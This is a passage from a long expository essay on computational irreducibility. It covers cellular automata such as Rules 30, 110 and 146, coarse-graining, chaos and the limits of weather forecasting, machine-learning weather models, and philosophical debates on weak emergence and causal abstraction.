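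A companion preprint, *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026), identifies exactly 24 elementary rules whose diagonals can be combined by XOR, in only one way, to form any finite sequence of 0s and 1s. Rule 30 is not one of them. The preprint also gives an upper bound on how complicated Rule 30's diagonals can become, but the bound grows like the Fibonacci numbers, so it does not rule out periods that increase exponentially with depth.

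Natal and Al-saadi found a way to compute row n of any one-dimensional cellular automaton with less than n² work. Applying Rule 30 k times amounts to a new rule in which each cell depends on the 2k + 1 cells k rows above it. For k = 3 that is seven cells, so a table with 2⁷ = 128 entries covers every case, and a program that uses the table can move down three rows at a time. Each increase of one in k lets the program skip another row but makes the table four times as large. The best compromise is to increase k in proportion to log n, which reduces the total work to about n²/log n.

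The method refutes the literal claim that nothing can reach row n of Rule 30 with less work than going through every row, at least on the usual assumption that looking up a table entry takes one unit of time. But it saves only a factor of log n, which is not what most people mean by a shortcut, and it hardly helps in practice. By the paper's estimate, a program using a table for 27 steps would need 4.5 petabytes to store it and would overtake an ordinary well-optimised program after about 60 years.

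### A definition that survives objections

Zwirn and Delahaye examine the usual informal definition, under which a system is irreducible if the only way to reach state n is to go through every earlier state. No system satisfies this definition if it is taken literally. For example, a program could simulate Rule 30 with the 0s and 1s swapped, then swap them back at the end. It would go through none of Rule 30's actual rows along the way, but it would save no work.

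One could instead require that no program be faster than step-by-step simulation. This requirement has to ignore constant factors, because a standard theorem shows that nearly any program on a Turing machine (the usual idealised computer) can be sped up by any fixed factor, roughly by packing many symbols into one. Even then, speed alone misses part of the idea, because a program might take as long as the simulation and still reach the answer by an unrelated route.

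Their repaired definition allows small departures from the original path. Let f(n) be the state after n steps, and let T(n) be the time that the most efficient step-by-step program needs to produce f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n). The average time per step is T(n)/n. The function f is irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n produces, along the way and in order, intermediate results r₁, r₂, … from which one fixed translating program can recover f(1), f(2), …. The time F(n) for each translation must be small compared with the average step:

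$$\frac{F(n)}{T(n)/n} \to 0.$$

From this they prove that no program can be faster than the fastest step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor. If one were, adding the translations as it runs would turn it into a step-by-step simulation with negligible extra computing time. It would then be faster than the fastest such simulation, which is impossible.

The time limit is too strict for Rule 30. Computing a row from the previous one takes about n operations, but so does writing it out, so no translating program can be fast enough. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, therefore allows a translation to take up to a constant multiple of T*(n)/n, where T* is the running time of the fastest program of any kind. With this change, the program that stores Rule 30's digits in reverse counts as following the same path. He also distinguishes functions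 that are irreducible at every n from those that are irreducible at infinitely many n. Otherwise, inserting a 1 between consecutive values would make an irreducible function reducible.

None of this shows that any particular system satisfies the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye left that as an open problem and listed Rule 30, Rule 110 and the powers of 2 in decimal notation among the candidates. The powers of 2 are reducible by their theorem. Zwirn observes that a program computing 3ⁿ can skip many of the smaller powers, because squaring 3ⁿ gives 3²ⁿ, and the same method works for 2ⁿ. Writing out every power up to 2ⁿ takes a number of operations proportional to n², whereas repeated squaring with a fast multiplication method needs only slightly more than n. Doubling a number looks at least as much like a step-by-step process as Rule 30 does, so the lack of an obvious shortcut is weak evidence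 of irreducibility.

Gorard's *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023) defines a computation that takes n steps on a fixed input as reducible if some other Turing machine gets the same result in fewer steps. A machine with the answer already stored can often do this. Another worry is that irreducibility may depend on how one represents a problem. Zwirn takes this point from work by Reisinger and colleagues, who turned a game with predictable rules into an equivalent one that appears irreducible.

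### What the general theorems prove

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 lacks a shortcut, but there are proofs that some other problems do. The *time hierarchy theorem* shows that computers can solve more problems when given enough extra time. For example, they can solve some problems in about n² log² n steps but not in n², where n is the length of the input.

The proof starts by supposing that a program P could take any program and its input and output that program's answer long before the program itself would finish. We could then write a program D that takes a program's text, uses P to find what that program would answer when given its own text, and outputs the opposite. D takes little longer than P. If we give D its own text, it outputs the opposite of what P predicts for it. So P is either wrong or not much faster than the program it predicts. The full proof adds a clock and accounts for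 the overhead. Zwirn and Delahaye conclude from the theorem that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of about log² n.

This is the sound part of Wolfram's 1985 argument, and it applies to any universal system that can simulate other computers efficiently, such as Rule 110. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Matthew Cook proved in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004) that Rule 110 can carry out any computation. On a suitable repeating background, small patterns travel through the row at constant speeds and collide, and Cook arranged the collisions to perform the steps of a simple universal system. The starting row must contain patterns that repeat forever in both directions.

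Cook's construction could need exponentially more steps than the computer it simulated. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, reduced the overhead to a polynomial. This makes predicting a cell of Rule 110 *P-complete*, which means that any problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated, with little computation, into a question about the value of a cell after a given number of steps. If many processors working together could always answer such questions in time proportional to a power of log n, where n is the size of the input, they could solve every polynomial-time problem that quickly. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

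So Rule 110 very probably has no quick test like Rule 90's that works for every starting row. However, the result depends on an unproved assumption, and it does not rule out smaller savings, such as a method that takes n^{1.1} steps instead of n².

Questions with no time limit can be harder still. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and the same limit applies to predicting a system that can run any program. Cristopher Moore (1990) showed in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* that even a single particle moving through a three-dimensional force field can simulate a Turing machine. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a particle will ever enter a given region, even if its starting position is known exactly.

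Others have since designed theoretical computers based on more familiar physics. In *Constructing Turing Complete Euler Flows in Dimension 3* (2021), Cardona, Miranda and colleagues found a steady flow of a frictionless fluid that can carry out any computation, in a curved space whose geometry they designed for it. In *Classical Billiards Can Compute* (2025), Miranda and Ramos obtained a similar result for a ball bouncing around a two-dimensional table. Such constructions typically store the machine's memory in the digits of an exact position, so a long program, like a long run of the doubling map, needs more precision than any real particle or fluid has.

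### Predictable runs of universal systems

All these results concern the worst case. Proving that no method can quickly predict every run of a system doesn't rule out a shortcut for nearly any run we choose. Wolfram himself notes, when discussing the prize questions, that universality guarantees that suitable starting rows exist but doesn't establish anything about a particular row.

Rule 110 is universal, but its run from a single 1 eventually becomes predictable. As Wolfram describes in *A New Kind of Science*, the pattern looks complicated for a few thousand steps, until the collisions end and only simple repeating structures remain. Anyone can then write down a much later row without computing the rows in between. Rule 30's run from a single 1 still looks random after a billion steps, but nobody has proved that the rule is universal. Even a proof of universality would not answer the three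 prize questions about Rule 30.

The Game of Life is universal too, yet *Hashlife*, an algorithm that Bill Gosper published in 1984, can often find what a Life pattern will look like after a trillion steps with far less computation than running them all. It relies on influences in Life spreading by at most one cell per step. A square block 16 cells wide therefore determines its central 8-by-8 block for the next four steps, whatever lies outside. A block 32 cells wide determines its central 16-by-16 block for eight steps, and so on.

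Hashlife works out the future of each distinct block once and stores it. To find the future of a large block, it combines the stored futures of smaller, overlapping ones. Each doubling of the block size doubles the number of steps it can jump, and if the same blocks keep recurring, nearly all the futures it needs are already stored. For a single glider, a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally across the grid, doubling the number of steps adds only a roughly fixed amount of work, so a computer can jump a billion billion steps ahead after about 60 doublings. The result is exact, and the method requires no prior information about the pattern's regularities.

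Hashlife is consistent with the theorems because its speed depends on repetition. Natal and Al-saadi point out that it performs poorly on chaotic patterns, in which the same large blocks rarely recur. But it does show that a particular run of a universal system can have a shortcut. Similarly, a universal computer can run a program that repeats a simple loop, which is easy to predict.

### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

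Wolfram thinks irreducibility is far more common than anyone has proved. He bases this on his *Principle of Computational Equivalence*, which says that almost all processes whose behaviour isn't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. If the principle is true, Rule 30 and many systems in nature should be universal, and neither a human mind nor an electronic computer would have a general advantage over them in predicting their behaviour.

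Despite its name, the principle is a conjecture. It suggested that a particular very small Turing machine was universal. Wolfram offered a prize in 2007 for settling the question, and within months someone proved that the machine was universal. But a few confirmed cases can't establish a claim about "almost all" processes, and Wolfram says there is not yet even an obvious way to begin a proof for Rule 30, his favourite example. It is also hard to say what would count against the principle, because "obviously simple" has no exact definition. If a complicated-looking system turned out to have a shortcut, a defender could reply that the system had been simple all along.

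Klaus Sutner (2003), in *Cellular Automata and Intermediate Degrees*, constructed automata that are neither simple nor universal in the usual sense. No algorithm can answer every question about their long-run behaviour, yet these questions are strictly easier than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. The principle allows exceptions, so these specially designed automata do not refute it. Ray Kurzweil (2002), in *Reflections on Stephen Wolfram's A New Kind of Science*, objects that universality is a poor measure of sophistication. However long Rule 110 runs, its patterns stay at about the same level of complexity and never develop into anything like an insect or a Chopin prelude. In his view, the program that a universal system runs is what matters, and we can learn little about that program from the principle.

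The principle also does not by itself establish irreducibility, because universality concerns which computations a system can perform, not how long they take. Cook's original construction showed that Rule 110 can perform any computation an ordinary computer can, though Rule 110 could be exponentially slower. A predictor could therefore be no more sophisticated, in Wolfram's sense, than the system it predicts and still finish long before it.

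## Can a system without a shortcut still be predicted at a coarser level?

An engineer can work out the pressure in a gas tank without knowing the position of every molecule. The molecules move in a very complicated way, but a short law relates the gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists call it coarse-graining when they replace detailed states with summaries that follow their own rule.

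In 2004 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tried predicting cellular automata at a coarser level. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they argue that irreducibility threatens physics only if physicists need perfectly detailed predictions, which they rarely do. Even if a system has no shortcut for predicting its individual cells, it might have one for predicting some summary of them.

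### Summarise then run, or run then summarise

Their method cuts the row into blocks of N cells, and a projection P turns each block into a single symbol. They then look for a rule that updates the shorter row of symbols. One step of this coarse rule must correspond to N steps of the original, because influences travel at most one cell per step and need N steps to cross a block.

Let a be any row, f_A the original rule and f_B the coarse rule. The requirement is

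$$P\left(f_A^{\,N}(a)\right) = f_B\left(P(a)\right) \quad \text{for every row } a.$$

One can run the original rule for N steps and then summarise the result, or summarise first and then run the coarse rule once. If the two results always agree, they also agree after any number of coarse steps, so one can discard the details at the start and still predict the summary. Causal abstraction, a method for testing explanations of neural networks, uses a similar condition.

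A computer can check the requirement because a block's state after N steps depends only on that block and its two neighbours, and the three blocks together have 2³ᴺ possible patterns. The projection fails if two patterns with the same three symbols lead to different symbols. Otherwise, the results form the table of the coarse rule.

Rule 90 passes the test with blocks of two cells if P maps each pair to the XOR of its cells. Two steps of Rule 90 set each cell to the XOR of the cells two places away on either side. Each pair's new symbol is therefore the XOR of the old symbols of the two neighbouring pairs, so the coarse rule is also Rule 90.

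### From Rule 146 to Rule 128

Rule 146 sets a cell to 1 if the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111, and to 0 otherwise. From most starting rows it produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells into blocks of three and count a block as 1 only if all three cells are 1.

To find the coarse rule, we can ask which five cells produce 111 in the row below. The middle three must be 001, 100 or 111, since only those patterns produce a 1. If they are 001, the next group of three to the right begins with 01, and neither 010 nor 011 produces a 1. The pattern 100 fails on the left for the same reason. If the middle three are 111, the outer two cells must also be 1, because 011 and 110 both produce 0. So only 11111 produces 111. By the same argument, it takes seven 1s to produce 111 after two steps, and nine after three.

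A block is therefore 111 after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were 111 before. This is Rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if all three cells above it are 1.

Rule 128 is easy to predict because every run of 1s loses one cell at each end per step. If Rule 146 starts with seven adjacent 111 blocks, with no others next to them, the coarse rule reduces them to five, three, one and then none, so the last one is gone after 12 steps of Rule 146. This holds whatever the rest of the row contains.

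Once the long stretches of 1s have gone, however, the coarse row stays all 0s, while Rule 146 can go on producing its random-looking pattern. The coarse description works by ignoring differences between blocks that share a symbol. Swapping one such block for another leaves the coarse row unchanged, but it can change Rule 146's pattern over a region that grows without limit.

Other summaries of the same rule ignore only differences that soon disappear. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld group Rule 146's cells into blocks of six and find two pairs of patterns whose differences die out after a few steps. However, merging each pair only reduces the number of symbols from 64 to 62.

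Rule 184 has a more useful summary. It is a simple model of one-lane traffic in which a 1 is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. If P counts the cars in each pair of cells, the three symbols 0, 1 and 2 follow a rule of their own. Stretches of 0 are empty road, stretches of 1 are mostly free-flowing traffic, and stretches of 2 are jams. Someone can therefore predict how a jam will move without following each car.

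### What the 240 successes are worth

For blocks of N cells, there are 2^{2ᴺ} − 2 projections onto two symbols, excluding the two that give every block the same symbol. That is 65,534 projections for blocks of four cells and more than four billion for blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all of them for blocks of up to four cells. For larger blocks, they instead merged two block patterns and then made every further merger that the equation required.

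They found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 rules for which they found none were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the rules made from these by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both. They did not know whether these rules have no coarse-graining or their computers were too slow to find one.

Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, is among the successes, but its coarse version is the trivial Rule 0, under which every cell immediately becomes 0. P assigns the symbol 1 to the five-cell block 01010 and 0 to every other block. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so all the symbols are 0 after one coarse step.

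This reduction is trivial. It predicts that one particular pattern will not appear, but it does not help answer any other question about Rule 110.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's main claim, that irreducible systems can be predictable at a coarser level, is literally true but poorly supported. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule they could count as proven to be irreducible, and they concede that its predictable behaviour is trivial. Rule 146 has a more informative summary, but nobody has proved that it lacks a shortcut.

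For the same reason, the figure of 240 is little evidence of how many rules have a useful summary. It mostly reflects which rules have a missing block. Only 30 elementary rules can produce every possible block, and the 16 failures are all among them. Each of the other 226 has some block that it never produces, so with long enough blocks it reduces to Rule 0, just as Rule 110 does. Rule 30, for example, can produce every block, because one can construct a row that leads to any given block by choosing the two rightmost cells freely and finding the others from left = new XOR (centre OR right).

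The 2006 paper gave a better example. Albert and Culik had designed a universal automaton with 14 cell values and left part of its rule table open. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in the missing rules so that a cell keeps its value in those cases. They could then summarise pairs of cells with four symbols that never change. This summary tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the more complicated activity around them. So a universal system can have a predictable and informative summary, even if it shows only that certain structures stay where they are.

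They also conjecture that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. The rule table for large blocks is enormous, but a short program can generate it by running the original rule, so the table has a low Kolmogorov complexity for its size. In their experiments, tables with lower complexity for their size were more likely to allow a coarse-graining. With blocks of two cells, they could reduce about a third of the elementary rules to two symbols, compared with about one in 16 million random rules with four cell values. The trend continued when they restricted the projections to exclude reductions like that of Rule 110. But they have not proved the conjecture, and even when a coarse-graining exists, it may be uninformative.

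*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) describes a much faster search. The program assigns symbols to the block patterns one at a time. When an assignment violates the equation, the program skips every projection that includes it. A laptop could then search all pairs of elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells, for which there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ projections. The program found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells. In 32 of them, the coarse rule is Rule 0 or Rule 255, which turns every cell into a 1.

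The same 16 rules still had no known coarse-graining, and Song and Grochow list as an open problem how to prove that none exists at any block size. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014) used another fast algorithm in *A novel algorithm for coarse-graining of cellular automata* and found that rules with a coarse-graining increasingly outnumber those without one as the blocks get larger.

A coarse summary that is sometimes wrong can be more informative than an exact one. Weeks, Polack and Stepney, in *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, measured how much information a coarse row carries about the original, taking three coarse cells and the corresponding six original cells at a time. Rule 162 reduces exactly to Rule 128, but after ten coarse steps this summary carries only 0.09 bits, because nearly all of its symbols are 0. An inexact reduction to Rule 170, which moves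 the row one place to the left at each step, carries 1.8 bits out of a possible 3. It makes mistakes, but it captures the diagonal stripes that last.

### Why weather forecasts have a horizon

Weather forecasters have to work with coarse descriptions, because nobody can measure every gust of wind. They also face chaos. In 1963 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, published a drastically simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

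$$\frac{dx}{dt}=10(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

Here x measures how fast the fluid circulates, y the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. Tiny errors in this model grow at an average rate that doesn't depend on their size, as in the logistic map, so precise enough measurements could in principle extend the forecast as far as we like.

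In 1969 Lorenz proposed a stricter limit for the real atmosphere, which contains eddies of many sizes. Small eddies change faster than large ones. An error in the smallest soon spoils the prediction of eddies twice as wide, and so on up to the pressure systems on a weather map. Suppose the last of these doublings takes a time T, the one before it takes rT, the one before that r²T, and so on, with r less than 1. However small the first error is, the total time is at most

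$$T + rT + r^2T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-r}.$$

In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide as another takes about 0.63 times as long to turn over. If an error takes one turnover time to spread through the eddies of each size, an error that starts in the very smallest eddies spreads through all sizes in about 2.7T, where T is the turnover time of the largest. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the forecast has a finite horizon even as the initial error shrinks towards zero. Many meteorologists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this rapid growth of very small errors.

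In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the usual two-week estimate of the limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out processes that matter for such an estimate. More realistic simulations suggest a limit of 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

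Forecasters can predict the weather further ahead if they accept less detail. In an ensemble forecast, they run a model dozens of times from slightly different starting states that all fit the measurements. If 35 of 50 runs bring rain on Saturday, they can report a 70% chance of rain. Averaging the runs removes the details that differ between them and keeps the large patterns they share. One study that Vonich and Hakim cite found some skill in such forecasts up to about 23 days ahead.

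Climate statistics remain predictable for much longer than daily weather. Nobody can say a year in advance whether it will rain in Chicago on 14 July, but that day will almost certainly be warmer than 14 January, because the seasons depend on sunlight and not on today's weather. Similarly, the logistic map's density remains predictable after its individual states no longer are.

### Weather models that take large steps

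Neural networks now compete with physics-based models at forecasting the weather. Most learn from about forty years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network takes the state of the atmosphere on a grid, calculates the state usually 6 to 24 hours later, and uses the result as its next input. A physics-based model advances by only minutes at each step.

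*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these networks outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures with a tiny fraction of the computation. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that GenCast, its network for ensemble forecasts, beat the leading physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures. Major forecasting centres have begun to use such models.

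One 24-hour step replaces roughly a hundred steps of a physics-based model. This is coarse-graining in both space and time, but the equation holds only approximately because eddies too small for the grid still affect the larger ones.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this coarseness is a major reason for the networks' accuracy. They ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, a network from Huawei, which take steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. They counted a forecast of the large-scale pressure pattern as useful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the seasonal average stayed above 0.6. The 24-hour version's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour version's for 2.0 days. Very small errors grew rapidly in the 1-hour version, much as they do in physics-based models, while in the 24-hour version they grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size.

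The 1-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up, which could explain part of its poor performance. A second experiment avoids this problem by using a later model of Lorenz's, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables did not develop rapid error growth, even with steps as short as the simulation's own. Networks given all the variables did develop it at that step length, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of slow-variable networks taking steps ten times as long.

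Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that a network can learn the average effect of small eddies on large ones without simulating the small ones, and so avoids the errors that would spread from them. This would also fit their results from a network trained to calculate past weather from present weather, which was useful for 6.5 days backwards, compared with 9.1 days forwards for a similar network. Running a physics-based model backwards fails quickly, because friction and mixing smooth out small differences, and reversing those processes makes small errors grow rapidly. A network that was never trained on the smallest scales largely avoids this problem.

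GenCast may have a similar gap. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) cites a test suggesting that GenCast underestimates error growth at the smallest and largest scales.

### A test of the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network that forecasts the weather in six-hour steps, to test how far ahead the weather is predictable. They began with estimated states of the atmosphere from 2020 and used gradient descent to adjust each one until GraphCast's output best matched the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in such estimates. Across 732 starting times, the adjustments reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In 61 cases with longer adjustment periods and higher numerical precision, predictions of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful for 27.5 days and still had statistically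 significant skill after 33 days.

The adjustments require knowledge of later weather, so these are not real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that there are starting states from which forecasts stay skilful for this long. They argue that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are most likely predictable for at least this long, and that small-scale errors may affect these patterns less than Lorenz's argument implies.

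The doubling map gives a reason to be cautious. For any finite record of lefts and rights, even one produced by coin flips, we can choose a starting number afterwards whose trajectory reproduces it, and doing so doesn't make the coin flips predictable. GraphCast has much less freedom than this, since its starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the longest sequence it had to match. But matching longer sequences required increasingly fine adjustments, as expected in a chaotic system.

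The adjustments also seem to correct some of GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the improvement still carries over to a different model, so the two-week limit for large-scale patterns is less certain than it once seemed. But nobody yet knows how to find these starting states in advance.

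### Questions that a summary cannot answer

A coarse description can answer only questions that don't depend on the detail it leaves out, and those may not be the questions people care about. The standard scores for weather models mostly measure how well they predict large-scale patterns, but people may most need warning of an unprecedented storm. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list such extremes among the known weaknesses of neural networks, and ask whether the missing small scales partly explain this. They are more worried about networks that simulate the climate over long periods, because these often learn from even coarser data, sometimes daily averages.

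Starting with a question and then looking for a summary that answers it can also fail. The long-run share of 1s in Rule 30's centre column is a very coarse quantity, yet it is the subject of one of Wolfram's unsolved prize questions.

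## Does running the rules step by step explain the result?

When a system has no known shortcut and no useful summary, we can still run its rule on a computer and record every state. Philosophers accept that such a record is correct but disagree about whether it explains the result. They have often used the Game of Life as an example in this debate.

### What only a simulation can tell us

The R pentomino is a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life. It grows into a disorderly mess that throws off gliders, and it isn't obvious whether it will ever stop growing. It stops after 1,103 steps, when the gliders have flown away and the patterns left behind, in a region of 51 by 109 cells, only stay still or flip back and forth. Bedau points out in *Weak Emergence* (1997) that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run the pattern.

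Bedau calls a large-scale fact about a system *weakly emergent* if we can derive it from the system's rule, starting state and any outside influences, but only by simulation. The rule still produces everything that happens. In strong emergence, which he finds "uncomfortably like magic", the whole would have causal powers that its parts don't account for.

Whether something is weakly emergent depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones people have found. Bedau imagines a calculator far faster than any human and argues that it would still have to simulate. If someone found a formula for the R pentomino's final size, that size would never have been weakly emergent. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau treats weak emergence as the same thing as computational irreducibility. Weak emergence is just as hard to prove; for example, nobody has shown that the R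 pentomino's final size has no derivation shorter than simulation.

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's (2013) objection that a definition based on what we can derive describes only our knowledge. Bedau (2008) had already argued, in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, that the tangled network of small-scale causes exists whether or not anyone studies it.

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all the steps that matter for trusting its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing them all. Humphreys argues that most simulations are essentially opaque to us because no person or group could follow so many operations.

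A process can be opaque without being weakly emergent. Nobody could check a cell-by-cell computation of Rule 90's millionth row by hand, even though there is a shortcut for computing that row. A patient team could check all 1,103 steps of the R pentomino by hand, but that wouldn't give them a shorter derivation.

Opacity also depends on which steps count as relevant. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may consider a step in a proof essential while another finds it too trivial to mention. A very long record may therefore contain only a few steps that matter for a particular question.

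### Is a complete record a complete explanation?

One answer is yes, because each cell's value results from the previous values of that cell and its eight neighbours. Those values arose in the same way, back to the starting state, and nothing else affects the outcome. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, whose argument Bedau discusses, holds that if small-scale causes are enough to produce a result, large-scale causes add nothing. On this view, we talk about gliders only because we can't keep track of all the cells.

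Others think an explanation must also tell us what would have happened if things had been different. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt this view from the philosopher James Woodward. For Woodward, explaining a result means identifying what made a difference to it, so that we could in principle change the result by changing those things.

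An explanation of this kind should also show which details did not matter. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who pointed out that a record of every molecule in a glass of water would be "a mountain of computer tape" in which we could hardly recognise turbulence or temperature. The philosopher Stephen Kellert argued in his 1993 book *In the Wake of Chaos* that chaos theory mainly gives us a qualitative understanding of how unpredictable behaviour arises and what overall patterns to expect. In the doubling map, for example, we understand why forecasts fail without knowing the thousandth state.

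### Why a distant cell turned on

A glider takes four steps to return to its original shape, one cell further along a diagonal:

```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
 .#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
 ..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
 ###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
 ....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

Suppose every other cell on the grid is dead, and our target is the cell 25 places diagonally down and to the right of the glider's bottom-right cell. The target comes alive at step 100, and we want to know why.

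At step 99, the cells above, to the left and diagonally above-left of the target were alive and its other five neighbours were dead, so the rule turned the target on at step 100. Each of those three neighbours was alive because of its own surroundings at step 98, and so on. The target's value at step 100 could depend on any of the 40,401 starting cells in a square 201 cells wide. Computing every cell that could affect it takes 1,333,300 updates. Listing only the five live cells at each step takes 505 entries.

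The other explanation is that a glider arrived. It started 25 cells away along the diagonal, and nothing was in its way. Gliders move one cell diagonally every four steps, so it took 4 × 25 = 100 steps.

We can prove this law about gliders. Only the 25 cells in a 5-by-5 block around the glider can be alive at the next step, so we can check its full four-step cycle with 100 cell updates. The rule is the same everywhere, so the cycle repeats for as long as the surroundings stay empty. The fact that the target turns on is therefore not weakly emergent. Bedau himself includes the glider among the patterns whose whole future we can derive from their first few steps.

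The short explanation, "a glider arrived", is also accurate. It leaves out how long the target stays on, but we can work that out from the glider's four shapes. The target is alive from step 100 to step 103, dead for three steps, alive again at step 107 and dead from then on. The cell rule has no exceptions, but Dennett (1991) notes in *Real Patterns* that claims about gliders need qualifications such as "usually" or "provided nothing encroaches", because stray debris on a crowded grid can destroy them.

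The biggest difference is in what-if questions. If the glider had started one cell further back along the diagonal, it would have arrived at step 104. We can't learn this from the list of updates, which covers a single run. Someone who considers the list a complete explanation could reply that we can answer every such question by changing the starting state and running the rule again.

Sometimes we need to run the rule step by step. If we remove the glider's top cell, what remains is not a glider, so the law about gliders doesn't tell us what the other four cells will do. Running the rule shows that within three steps they become a "beehive", a six-cell pattern that never changes, so the target stays dead.

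But each run gives the result for only one starting pattern. Once we know that the glider is what matters, we can work out the results for many patterns at once. Suppose we add one live cell at least three cells away from the glider. It has no live neighbours, and no dead cell touches both it and the glider, so it dies at the first step and changes nothing else. This covers all but 49 of the 40,401 starting cells. We could confirm it with 40,352 separate runs, but we would not learn from them why the extra cell makes no difference. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* similarly divides the possible disturbances to a glider into those that destroy it and those that don't.

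### When the record is all there is

Some results have no better explanation than a step-by-step record of how they came about. Bedau compares two streams of six evenly spaced gliders. In one, a disorderly region happens to emit all six, and he accepts that the histories of the individual cells are the whole explanation. In the other, the gliders come from a glider gun, a pattern that emits one at regular intervals. Here the cell histories leave out the important fact that many other arrangements of cells would have produced the same stream, provided they formed the right kind of gun.

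He makes the same point about a transit strike that causes a traffic jam and makes everyone in an office late. We could explain each person's lateness by listing the cars in front of them. But with so many extra cars on the road, everyone would have been late even if different cars had been in front of them. I find this a convincing way to settle the dispute, because a list of details explains less the more those details could change without changing the result.

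Dennett proposes that a large-scale pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every cell's value, whether or not anyone has found that description. One of his examples is a Life pattern of about ten trillion cells that works as a chess-playing computer. Someone who knew what it was could predict much of its future by thinking about good chess moves, though they would occasionally be wrong.

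But short descriptions don't always help us understand. Rule 30's rows pass Dennett's test because they have a short specification. So does our glider example, whose entire history follows from the Life rule and five starting cells. Describing the pattern as a glider doesn't shorten that specification, but it saves a lot of computation and identifies what matters. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) questions Dennett's test on other grounds, arguing that data scientists' practice complicates his view of high-level models as compressed versions of detailed behaviour.

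### Testing an explanation by intervening

A short explanation can sound right and still be wrong. *Causal abstraction* tests whether a high-level account matches the system it describes. The account and the system must both be written as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. *Intervening* on a model means overriding some of these rules, for example by holding a variable at a chosen value.

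Let L be the detailed model and H the high-level one. The map τ translates the values of L's variables into values of H's, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. If Run gives the values of all the variables after a model has run, Geiger and colleagues require that

$$\tau\left(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\right) = \mathrm{Run}\left(H_{\omega(i)}\right)$$

for every intervention i that has a high-level counterpart. In other words, intervening and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then intervening. The coarse-graining condition for cellular automata is similar, but it compares only undisturbed runs.

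In the glider example, we can move all five live cells back one place and run the rule, or move "the glider" back one place and use the law about gliders. Both methods give step 104. The condition doesn't apply to deleting one cell, because that change has no counterpart in an account that mentions only whole gliders.

Geiger and colleagues also give an example with a small neural network they designed by hand. It takes two pairs of 0s and 1s and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the digits match in both pairs or in neither. In the high-level account, the network first checks whether the digits in each pair match, then compares the two answers.

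Two units in the network handle the first pair. One computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with 0, so their outputs are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂. Two more units do the same for the second pair. The remaining units combine these four numbers and output 0 if the pairs are alike and 0.01 if they are not.

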